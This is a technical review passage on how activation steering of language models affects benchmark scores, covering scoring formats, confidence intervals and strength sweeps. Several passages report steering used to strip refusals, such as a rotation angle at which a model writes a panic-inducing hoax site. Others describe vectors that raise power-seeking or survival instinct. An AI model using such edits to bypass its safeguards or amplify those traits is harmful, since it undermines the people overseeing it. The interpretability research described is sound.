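# Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmark Losses in Activation-Steered Language Models

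## How activation steering works and what the benchmarks test

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without changing its weights. Researchers have used it to make models refuse more or fewer requests, flatter users less, or write in a different mood. The main alternatives are prompting, which puts instructions into the text, and fine-tuning, which retrains the weights. Steering takes less compute than fine-tuning. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) prepared an intervention for a model with 7 billion parameters in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two.

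The model uses the edited activations for every task it performs, so steering it to be less sycophantic, meaning less ready to agree with whatever the user says, can also make it worse at chemistry questions or arithmetic. Researchers measure this benchmark loss by giving the steered and unsteered models the same general tests and comparing their scores. Published losses range from nothing measurable to 47 percentage points. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest loss, on grade-school arithmetic, after steering Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model strongly towards refusal. At the milder setting the paper suggests for balanced use, the loss on the same test was about 12.5 points.

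### The residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard description of this process. Each layer takes its input from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

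A layer and a token position together identify an activation. The layer is its depth in the model, and the token position is its place in the text. Llama 2 7B Chat, the 2023 Meta model used in much of the early steering work, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 vectors, counting one per token after each layer.

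Anything added to the residual stream stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it, so a single steering edit a third of the way up the model can reach every layer above it.

### The steering step

The basic edit is one line of arithmetic:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position. The steering vector v has as many entries as x and points in a direction linked to some behaviour. The signed coefficient α sets how far to push x and which way along v, and the next layer receives x′ in place of x. In a toy model with three numbers per vector, x = (3, −1, 2), v = (0, 1, 0.5) and α = 2 give x′ = (3, 1, 3). Changing α to −2 pushes x the opposite way and gives x′ = (3, −3, 1).

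Steering requires choosing a layer, a coefficient and the token positions where the vector is added. The layer and coefficient together make up the operating point. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, and they suspected that this limited how strongly they could steer the model before its text got worse.

Coefficients are hard to compare across papers. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) uses a direction of length one, whereas Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviours, so α = 2 means a different push in each paper. Even within one model, the residual stream gets longer with depth, so the same push is relatively weaker at later layers. Some studies therefore report relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer.

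### Building a vector from paired examples

Most later papers compare their methods with contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method in the Panickssery paper. CAA starts from a set of two-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other does not. Braun gives an example for myopia, the preference for small rewards now over larger ones later, in which the question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Two copies of the prompt are identical except that one ends with the letter for the 10 dollars and the other with the letter for the 100.

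The model processes both copies, and the researcher records the residual stream at the answer letter in each. Subtracting the second recording from the first gives a difference vector for that question. The steering vector is the average of these differences over all N questions:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it)]

where a(·) stands for the recorded activation at the chosen layer. The subtraction removes most of what the two copies share, such as the topic and the wording. The averaging removes quirks of single questions. If two pairs give differences of (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), the average is (1, 0), and only the part common to both survives. Braun used 250 pairs per vector. The letters themselves are a nuisance here, because activations at an "A" always differ from activations at a "B". If the myopic answer were always B, the average would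 partly encode "B", so the questions have to vary which letter goes with the behaviour.

Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by testing every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1. Layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. A positive coefficient should bring out more of the behaviour and a negative one less. In their example, a user proposes eating dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector at +2, the model generated a reply calling this a great idea. At −2, it generated a refusal to recommend the diet that mentioned sugar, calories and fat.

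Adding a vector does not always increase the behavior it represents, though. On multiple-choice questions in the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the sycophancy vector with coefficient 1 lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered that probability to 0.56.

### Other ways to edit activations

Some studies steer with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that converts an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Each feature has its own direction and often an interpretable meaning. The SAE that O'Brien and colleagues trained on Phi-3 Mini has 24,576 features, of which 32 are active at any token. Clamping means fixing one feature's strength at a constant value and converting the list back into an activation. O'Brien and colleagues also add back the part of the activation that the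 SAE fails to capture, so clamping reduces to x′ = x + (c − f)d, where d is the feature's direction, f its natural strength and c the clamp value. This is the same steering step as before, except that the coefficient, c − f, varies by token.

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation x that lies along a direction d. If d has length one, the result is x′ = x − (x·d)d, where x·d measures how much of d the activation contains. Ablation requires no choice of coefficient, but it can only reduce the activation's component along a behaviour's direction to zero, not make it negative.

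Vu and Nguyen instead rotate the activation. They pick a plane that contains the behaviour's direction and turn the part of the activation within that plane to a chosen angle, keeping its length and leaving all other directions unchanged. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Alibaba, for a hoax website meant to cause panic. At 20 degrees the model refused, at 100 it only described what such a site might look like, and at 200 it wrote the hoax. They argue that rotation suits current models because these models rescale the stream before each layer's computations, so its direction carries most of the information.

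*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) partly supports this. Across seven models, simple classifiers detected a concept about as well from an activation's direction as from the full activation, but performed close to chance when given only its length. However, the paper also finds that length can determine whether a strongly steered model remains usable, so two edits that change behaviour equally may harm the model by different amounts if only one preserves length.

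### What the benchmarks ask

Nine tests come up repeatedly in this literature. The chance level is the score a model would get by guessing.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Form of the answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | One of four letters | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | Grade-school science questions | One option, usually of four | About 25% |
| HellaSwag | What happens next in a short scene | One of four endings | 25% |
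| TriviaQA | Trivia facts | A few words of free text | Near 0 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a popular misconception | One option or free text, depending on the version | Depends on the version |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | Worked solution ending in a number | Near 0 |
| MATH | School competition mathematics | Worked solution ending in an exact answer | Near 0 |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check | Free text | No fixed level |
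| HumanEval | Short Python functions | Code that has to pass tests | Near 0 |

MMLU is the usual measure of knowledge. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 questions from practice exams and similar sources, on subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. They took the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, one of several scoring formats now in use. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score roughly 90%.

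ARC-Challenge, which is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, tests science knowledge and reasoning. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, filled it with the science questions that two simple algorithms both got wrong, one that searched for matching text and one that counted which words occur together. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking the model to pick the likeliest continuation of a scene. An item might describe a woman sitting down at a piano, where the likeliest continuation is that she puts her fingers on the keys. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, used machine-written wrong endings and kept the ones that fooled other models. People scored above 95%, and the best models of the time scored below 48%.

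TriviaQA gives no options, so the model has to produce the answer itself, and a program compares its reply with a list of accepted answers. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people commonly get wrong, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. It is harder to use for measuring losses when researchers steer for truthfulness, as some do, because a higher score then shows that the steering worked but not whether the model kept its other abilities.

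GSM8K and MATH both require the model to write out its working. In a typical GSM8K problem, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. MATH problems come from competitions for secondary-school students and are much harder. IFEval has 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as using a certain keyword at least three times. HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and a solution counts only if it passes every test.

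Several of these benchmarks are poor tests for ranking current frontier models, which score close to the ceiling on them. This is much less of a problem for detecting a loss, since a high starting score leaves plenty of room to fall. A low starting score is more worrying. Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2020 that GPT-3 models of up to 13 billion parameters scored about 25% on MMLU, which is the score expected from guessing on its four-option questions. Steering could have severely damaged such a model while hardly changing its score.

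### Percentage points and relative change

Losses in this report are in percentage points, the difference between two scores. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped their refusal feature at 10, the MMLU score of Phi-3 Mini fell from 68.80% to 58.62%, a loss of 10.2 points and a relative drop of 14.8%. Papers do not always distinguish the two measures. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, describe a rise in refusals of unsafe prompts from 58.33% to 90.65% as a "32.32% increase", which is the difference in points. The relative increase is 55%.

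Neither figure is adjusted for guessing. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so Phi-3 Mini started 43.8 points above chance and lost 23% of that margin. This adjustment matters more when questions have fewer options. Panickssery and colleagues cut MMLU to two options per question, which raises chance to 50%, and measured the average probability the model gave to the correct one. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered Llama 2 13B Chat's score from 0.63 to 0.57, a loss of nearly half its margin over guessing.

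## How a benchmark loss is measured, and how the scoring changes the answer

A benchmark loss depends on how researchers turn a model's output into a score, how many questions they ask, and which baseline score they compare the steered score with. Steering papers differ on all three, so their losses are hard to compare. In a worked example below, the same damage to a model lowers its score by 15 points in one test format and 7.5 in another.

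### Scoring formats

The usual MMLU format takes the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer and reports the share of correct answers. HellaSwag's options are whole sentences, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in each ending and picks the ending with the highest average. Summing them instead would penalise long endings, because every extra token lowers the total.

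An answer letter is a single token, which leaves little room for errors to build up. It also limits how much steering the model receives. Panickssery et al. and Raj both add the vector only after the user's prompt, so the model reads the question unsteered and the vector acts on at most a few tokens before the letter. A model that writes a 200-token solution is steered at every token.

Comparing only the four answer letters can hide a failure. Suppose steering makes "I" the likeliest next token because the model is about to write "I cannot help with that". The researcher still records the highest-ranked of the four letters as the model's answer, and it may be correct. The format can also exaggerate a loss. Braun describes earlier experiments in which models favoured particular answer tokens, such as A over B, even when the training data for the vector were balanced. A vector that biases the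 model towards A lowers its score on questions whose answer is another letter, although the model may know as much as it did before. Counting how often the steered model picks each letter would reveal this bias.

Some papers report the average probability the model gives the right answer instead of accuracy, and the two can differ sharply. If a model gives every right answer on a two-option test a probability of 0.9 and steering lowers this to 0.6, the average probability falls by 30 points, but the model still prefers the right answer every time, so accuracy stays at 100%. If steering instead lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49 on every question, accuracy falls from 100% to zero while the average probability falls by only 2 points. Real cases are less extreme. Average probability captures small shifts that don't change any answers, while accuracy is closer to what a user would notice.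 Raj uses accuracy for the benchmarks and probability for the steered behaviour, so a 10-point gain in behaviour and a 3-point benchmark loss in that paper are in different units.

The third common format is written reasoning that ends in an answer. GSM8K and MATH use it, and researchers sometimes apply it to MMLU too. In this format, errors can build up across steps. For example, suppose a solution has eight steps, the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the answer. The model then solves 92% of the problems. If steering cuts the reliability of each step to 97%, it solves 78%, so a 2-point loss per step becomes a 14-point loss per problem. This calculation probably overstates the effect, because real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. Still, Raj's results fit the general idea. Settings chosen to keep multiple-choice losses within 3 points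 lost an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K.

Written answers also need a rule for replies that contain no usable answer. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) told models to reason through MMLU questions and mark the final choice with an answer tag, and they counted a reply without a valid tag as wrong. This makes sense for a user, who gets no answer either way. But the loss then combines questions the model can no longer solve with questions it solved but answered in the wrong format. Sprejer and colleagues found that missing tags went together with incoherent replies, which suggests that most of the untagged replies were real failures.

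The other option is to leave such replies out. Raj did this in a separate test of steered behaviour in free text, where a few sets of matched replies still contained one that had not ended after 4,096 tokens. This is reasonable for judging tone or sycophancy, but on a benchmark it would inflate the steered model's score by removing the replies that steering damaged most.

### The two-option test on Llama 2

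Panickssery and colleagues published the best-known early test of benchmark loss under steering in December 2023. They drew ten random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 570 in all, and rewrote each as a choice between the right answer and one wrong answer, randomly labeled A and B. They measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the right letter, which was 0.63 without steering. They repeated the test with each of their seven steering vectors at layer 14, adding it once with a coefficient of +1 and once with −1.

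| Steering vector | Score after subtracting (change in points) | Score after adding (change in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.57 (−6) | 0.64 (+1) |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 (−5) | 0.64 (+1) |
| Survival instinct | 0.59 (−4) | 0.65 (+2) |
| Corrigibility | 0.59 (−4) | 0.64 (+1) |
| Myopic reward | 0.61 (−2) | 0.65 (+2) |
| AI coordination | 0.61 (−2) | 0.62 (−1) |
| Refusal | 0.64 (+1) | 0.59 (−4) |

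Panickssery and colleagues concluded that, with some variation, steering did not significantly affect MMLU performance. Braun later summarized the loss as a couple of percentage points. The average loss across all fourteen steered scores is 1.4 points, but the effect depended on whether the vector was added or subtracted. Adding a vector usually raised the score slightly, and only the refusal vector lowered it by more than a point. Subtracting a vector lowered the score in six of seven cases, by 2 to 6 points. The two largest losses came from subtracting the hallucination and sycophancy vectors, which is the direction most developers would want for those behaviors.

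These losses look small partly because the unsteered model scored only 13 points above the 50% floor. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest. It would score 40% on a test with free answers, where guessing almost never works, 55% with four options and 70% with two. If steering cuts the share it knows to 25%, its scores fall to 25%, about 44% and 62.5%. The same loss of knowledge therefore lowers the score by 15 points with free answers, about 11 with four options and 7.5 with two.

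By the same reasoning, the drop from 0.63 to 0.57 under hallucination steering would be about 9 points on the usual four-option MMLU. This conversion is rough because Panickssery and colleagues measured probability, not accuracy, and because removing two wrong options also makes questions easier for a model with partial knowledge, by an amount that depends on which options are removed.

### A learned vector with almost no measured loss

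Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test and found almost no change. Their method, bi-directional preference optimization, trains the steering vector instead of averaging activations to get it. Each training pair contains two full responses to the same question, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. At random steps, training flips the vector's sign and swaps which response it makes more likely, so that subtracting the finished vector produces the opposite behaviour.

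The capability test measured accuracy on 1,710 MMLU questions, 30 from each subject. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 0.459 without steering. It was then steered with four persona vectors, each at +1 and −1, for power-seeking, wealth-seeking, survival instinct and willingness to accept less helpful, harmless and honest goals. All eight steered scores were between 0.454 and 0.460, so the largest loss was half a percentage point, or about nine questions.

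The 50% floor cannot explain why these results differ from the earlier study's, because this model started about 21 points above the four-option chance level. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since accuracy does not change when probabilities shift but the top answer stays the same. The studies also used different models and vectors. Cao and colleagues chose persona vectors because they presumed them to be unrelated to knowledge. Their MMLU table omits the vector that made the model answer 73% of a set of malicious questions.

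Steering strength matters as well. The MMLU runs used strengths of +1 and −1, but some of the most striking examples use +2. Asked whether it would want to be President of the United States, the model gave a hedged answer with the power-seeking vector at +1 and a definite yes at +2. The near-zero MMLU loss was therefore measured at the milder setting.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A benchmark score varies slightly with the choice of questions, and the standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a score of 0.63 on 570 questions, the standard error is at most 2 points, so most of the one-point and two-point changes in the Llama 2 table could be noise. Panickssery and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for these changes.

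Researchers can reduce the noise by asking the steered and unsteered models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. This is a paired comparison. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference, so only the changed answers matter. If a share b of the answers turns from right to wrong and a share c turns from wrong to right, then over n questions:

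loss = b − c

standard error = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

In an invented example, steering changes 6% of the answers to 1,500 questions from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. That is 90 answers lost and 45 gained, a loss of 3 points. The standard error is √[(0.09 − 0.0009) / 1,500], or about 0.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the change in score runs from about −4.5 to −1.5 points. If the whole interval must fall within the capability budget, this setting passes a budget of 5 points but fails one of 3, even though its measured loss is exactly 3. To pass the stricter budget, a setting needs a measured loss well below 3 points, or a loss slightly below 3 points measured on many more questions.

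Pairing matters a lot here. Suppose the unsteered model scored 70% and the steered model 67%, and the researcher treated the scores as coming from separate sets of 1,500 questions. The standard error would be about 1.7 points and the lower bound on the change about −6.3 points, so the same setting would fail the 5-point budget too.

Tight budgets can also reject harmless settings. If steering turned 2% of the answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the measured loss would be zero, but with 1,500 questions the lower bound would fall just below −1 point, and the setting would fail a 1-point budget. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Raj, who uses budgets of 1, 3 and 5 points, acknowledges that failures at 1 point may reflect cautious confidence bounds as well as real damage.

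The same formula applies to the result from Cao and colleagues, who did not publish how many individual answers changed. If 2% did, a half-point loss over 1,710 questions would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. The true effect could then range from a tiny gain to a loss of slightly over 1 point, which still supports their claim that the damage was small.

Raj calculates the bounds with a paired bootstrap instead of the formula. Each round draws 1,500 questions at random from the original 1,500, allowing repeats, keeps each question's steered and unsteered answers together, and calculates the change in accuracy. Raj runs 10,000 rounds, and the lower bound is the value that only 2.5% of the results fall below. A setting has to meet the budget on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag separately, so a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another.

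Choosing the best setting introduces another error. A researcher who tests eight coefficients and keeps the strongest one that passes will tend to pick one that did well by chance on those questions. Raj deals with this by testing the chosen coefficient on 1,500 new MMLU questions and not picking another if it fails.

Small samples are a common weakness in tests with written answers, because long replies take more computing time. Raj's GSM8K test used 64 questions, so each answer is worth 1.6 points. The average loss across the 56 steering settings was above 10 points, but only 14 settings had an interval that excluded zero loss. The average is more reliable than the result for any single setting, but it is less certain than 3,584 answers would suggest, because all 56 settings used the same 64 questions.

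### The choice of baseline

This report measures benchmark loss against the usual baseline, the unsteered model given the same prompts, to isolate the vector's effect.

A steered model can also be compared with a prompted one, which is often a useful baseline for a developer, since anyone who wants a funnier chatbot can ask it to be funny. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that chooses SAE features to match a plain-language request. On Llama 3.1 8B the steered model scored 46.3% on MMLU, against 64.1% for the unsteered model and 66.2% for the prompted one, a loss of 17.8 points from the unsteered score or 19.9 from the prompted score. The drop "from 66% to 46%" in their abstract uses the prompted score. On Llama 3.3 70B the corresponding losses are 12.1 and 13.5 points.

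A prompted baseline is only fair if the prompt and the vector change the behaviour by similar amounts. In the same study, steering changed the smaller model's behaviour more than prompting did (3.34 against 2.98 on a five-point scale). Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, handle this by measuring each method at several strengths and comparing the change in behaviour with the side effects. They define a side effect as the unsteered score minus the steered score on the same prompts, and treat prompting as a competing method with its own side effects. On Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, no activation steering method produced a stronger effect than their best prompting method without causing larger side effects overall.

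Steering with an SAE adds a third possible baseline, the model with the SAE inserted and no feature changed. An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so inserting one can lower accuracy even with no feature clamped. Suppose a model scores 70% normally, 66% with the SAE inserted and 60% once a feature is clamped. The whole intervention lowers accuracy by 10 points, of which the SAE's errors cause 4 and the clamping causes 6. The 10-point loss matters to a developer, who would have to run the SAE anyway, while the 6-point loss is the relevant one for a researcher studying whether a behaviour is entangled with general ability.

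O'Brien and colleagues use the original model without the SAE as their baseline. They add back the SAE's error, so inserting the SAE without clamping anything should leave the activations unchanged apart from rounding. A baseline with the unclamped SAE inserted should therefore give nearly the same scores, and the losses in their main results come almost entirely from clamping. This does not hold for SAE methods that discard the error.

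### What recent papers state

Recent papers generally name their baseline. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) plots MMLU accuracy on Llama 3.3 70B against the unsteered model, and one of its methods stays within about 3 points of that baseline at the strengths chosen for use. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) measures MMLU with DeepEval, a public software library, and gives the 25% chance level, so a reader can see how close a strongly steered model is to guessing.

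Papers are less consistent in how they report uncertainty. Raj gives a confidence bound for every protected benchmark, and Sprejer and colleagues report that their differences between steering and prompting are statistically significant. Their test used 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and repeated them for 14 behaviours. The 2,394 replies per method for each model therefore cover only 171 separate questions. They also tested a single steering strength, the vendor's default, and note that a lower one might have caused a smaller loss.

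## How the loss grows with steering strength

Weak steering usually lowers a model's scores on general benchmarks only slightly, but strong enough steering can leave the model unable to answer at all. To measure the loss between these extremes, researchers steer one model at many coefficients, run the same benchmark at each, and compare every score with the unsteered baseline. Scores tend to be nearly flat around a coefficient of zero and to fall on both sides. The width of the flat range varies with the model, the vector and the layer, so developers need to find where it ends to choose a usable steering strength.

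### An early sweep on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported one of the first large sweeps of steering strength. The researchers picked 29 features, most of them linked to social bias or politics, from an SAE with millions of features that they had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They steered by adding a constant amount of one feature's direction to the residual stream, both while the model read the question and while it answered. They called this amount the steering factor and tried nine values from −20 to 20.

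For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, followed the same pattern, although *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) describes the range there as only "mostly shared" across features. Anthropic called the range a sweet spot because steering within it still changed behaviour. For example, turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%.

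The appendix includes sample replies for a feature linked to awareness of gender bias. The prompt asked the model to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model gave several endings, with both male and female nurses. At a steering factor of 5, it gave one ending and added a remark about nursing as a historically female profession. At a factor of 12, it stopped doing the task and rambled ungrammatically about women in elementary teaching.

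The curves are noisy, even near a steering factor of zero, because the researchers estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question. The nine factors tested between −20 and 20 are also about five apart on average, so a feature whose loss set in at 6 could look the same as one whose loss set in at 9. Part of the agreement among the 29 features may come from these wide steps. A factor of 5 doesn't necessarily represent the same steering strength in another model or SAE.

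### Relative strength

Raw steering coefficients are hard to compare between layers and papers, and even harder between models. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, point out that residual streams differ in length by orders of magnitude between models, so α = 2 can be a small change in one model and a very large one in another.

Raj corrects for the length of the vector as well as that of the stream. Vectors for different behaviours have different natural lengths, so Raj first rescales all the vectors at a layer to their average length, m. Raj then measures r, the average length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer, and defines relative strength as

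η = |α| · m / r

The same coefficient can give a different η at another layer or in another model. As an invented example, suppose the residual stream at an early layer has a typical length of 20 and the steering vectors there have length 4. A coefficient of 1 then gives η = 4/20 = 0.2. At a later layer of the same model, the stream has length 80 and the vectors have length 8, so a coefficient of 1 gives η = 0.1, and reaching 0.2 takes a coefficient of 2. In a different model, with a stream of length 200 and vectors of length 5, a coefficient of 1 gives η = 0.025, and reaching 0.2 takes a coefficient of 8.

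If the steering vector is at right angles to the activation, the relative strength η is the tangent of the angle by which steering turns the activation. At η = 0.2 the activation turns by about 11 degrees and becomes 2% longer. At 0.5 it turns by 27 degrees and becomes 12% longer, and at 1 it turns by 45 degrees and becomes 41% longer. A vector that points partly along the activation turns it less and changes its length more.

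Yu and colleagues use nearly the same measure. Their vectors have length one, so they divide the coefficient by r and keep its sign. A relative strength of −0.2 therefore means subtracting a vector one-fifth as long as the typical activation. They measure r at the last token of 10,000 web documents, while Raj averages over unsteered activations from calibration data. Relative strengths are therefore only roughly comparable between the two studies.

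Steering at the same relative strength can have different effects. Raj steered four models at η = 0.2 at seven depths and measured how much steering one behaviour shifted the others. The average shift was about 3.6 points of probability at 42% of the model's depth and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six depths. Relative strength also does not account for the number of steered tokens. A vector added once, at the end of the prompt, disturbs the model less than the same vector added at every token of a long answer.

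### Two sweeps with moral vectors

Yu and colleagues built their steering vectors from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they averaged the model's activations on about 200 scenarios and subtracted the average on contrasting ones, such as breaches of social convention. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's score on a moral values questionnaire changed almost in proportion to steering strength.

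The benchmark loss was measured on 11 models, which answered the same 2,000 MMLU questions at nine relative strengths from −0.4 to 0.4. The steering layer for each model was chosen by how strongly the questionnaire score responded there. Four of the models came in both a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to act as an assistant. The table gives the layer, the unsteered MMLU score and the change in points for these pairs.

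| Model | Layer | Unsteered score | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 14 | 62.90 | −2.85 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 14 | 60.25 | −0.65 | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 3 | 70.40 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 18 | 68.90 | −5.20 | −2.15 | +0.05 | −1.30 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, tuned | 15 | 75.15 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
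| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 25 | 76.65 | −1.25 | −0.90 | +0.35 | −0.80 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 11 | 57.65 | −0.90 | −0.15 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 31 | 56.40 | −4.65 | −1.85 | −2.25 | −4.35 |

No model lost more than 2.25 points at relative strengths up to 0.2 in either direction, and nine of the eleven lost less than one point. Yu and colleagues therefore kept their main experiments within that range. The result for the tuned Qwen3 30B, one of the nine, is uninformative because the model scored 26.45% before steering, barely above chance. Its base version scored 76.25% in another part of the study, so the problem is probably in how the test scored the tuned model's answers.

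The worst-hit models lost points at a fairly steady rate beyond a strength of 0.2. Subtracting the vector from the base Qwen2.5 7B lowered its score by 0.95, 2.15, 3.45 and 5.20 points at strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The sweep showed no sudden collapse like the one in Claude 3 Sonnet, though one might occur at higher strengths. Adding the vector to the same model at 0.4 lowered its score by 1.30 points, a quarter of the loss from subtracting it.

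A few scores rose slightly at low strength, as in Yang and colleagues' tests. On a test of 2,000 questions, gains of up to about half a point could easily be noise.

Yu and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models withstand steering better than base models, but this is hard to judge because in three of the four pairs they steered the base model at a much later layer. For example, they steered the base Mistral at layer 31 of 32 and the tuned one at layer 11. They used the same layer for both models only in the Llama pair, where the tuned model lost 2.85 points and the base model lost 0.65 at a strength of −0.4.

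Their losses may also be low because they steered only the last token of the prompt and scored a single answer letter.

The study also tested vectors that combined, for each foundation, the directions of the ten SAE features closest to the original vector. On the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, these SAE vectors lowered the benchmark score by about 3.4 points at a relative strength of 0.2 in either direction, compared with at most 0.6 points for the original vectors. Even at +0.1, the SAE vectors lowered it by 1.56 points. The other three models in this part of the study lost at most 1.3 points at 0.2. The Llama comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different layers and had different unsteered scores. The SAE vectors also changed the questionnaire answers more than the original vectors did in 17 of 20 comparisons, so a developer could have used a lower strength to get the same change in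 behaviour.

Some goals seem to need steering strengths well above 0.2. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a study of steering SAE features to make a model dwell on one landmark, reports an optimal strength of about half a layer's typical activation, with a small usable range. Yu and colleagues did not test strengths that high, so their small MMLU losses are weak evidence about steering of this kind.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, steered only Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at every token, to control how much the context of a moral dilemma affects the model's answer. In one dilemma, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill a gang leader. Sauter and Schirmer varied such dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule (consequentialist), describing the victims' suffering vividly (emotional), or turning the strangers into the reader's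 family (relational).

For each kind of change they built a steering vector from the activation differences between the altered and the original dilemmas, giving more weight to dilemmas where the change had made the model readier to break the rule. After adding the vector, they rescaled the activation to its original length. If x is the activation, v the vector and |x| the length of x, the edited activation is

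x̃ = |x| · (x + αv) / |x + αv|

A larger coefficient therefore rotates the activation further without making it longer. The table gives the MMLU score, in per cent, at seven of the eleven tested coefficients.

| Vector | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 67.7 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| Emotional | 65.8 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 66.9 |
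| Relational | 65.7 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 |

Scores fell slowly as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction. The loss never exceeded one point between −2 and 2, and it was between 1.0 and 3.1 points at the ends of the range. The loss also grew faster at strengths farther from zero. Subtracting the emotional vector increased the loss by 0.5 points from 0 to −1 and by 0.9 points from −4 to −5.

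The three vectors also differed in how large the MMLU loss was for a given change in behaviour. Sauter and Schirmer fitted a straight line to the change in the model's moral choices. By that fit, a coefficient of −5 lowers the probability of the rule-breaking answer by about 11 points with the consequentialist vector and 8.5 points with the relational one. The MMLU losses were 1.1 and 3.1 points, so the relational vector caused between three and four times as much loss for the same change in behaviour. Comparing the vectors this way also avoids the problem that they kept their natural lengths, so α = −5 may be a different relative strength for each.

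The reported overall trade-off is 1 to 3 points across MMLU, HellaSwag and ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, but the loss on ETHICS was sometimes larger. At a coefficient of −5, the consequentialist vector lowered the average ETHICS score from 65.5% to 61.5%. This average understates the change because two of the test's five parts stayed at exactly 49.7% and 50.1% for every vector and coefficient, which suggests that the model gave the same answer to every question in them. The other three parts lost 6.6 points on average. Some of that loss may be intended, since the vectors are supposed to change moral judgments.

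### The strongest steering within a capability budget

A developer has to choose one steering strength. Raj starts from the capability budget, the largest loss the developer will accept, and looks for the strongest steering that stays within it. Raj uses CAA to steer Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues studied, including sycophancy and AI coordination.

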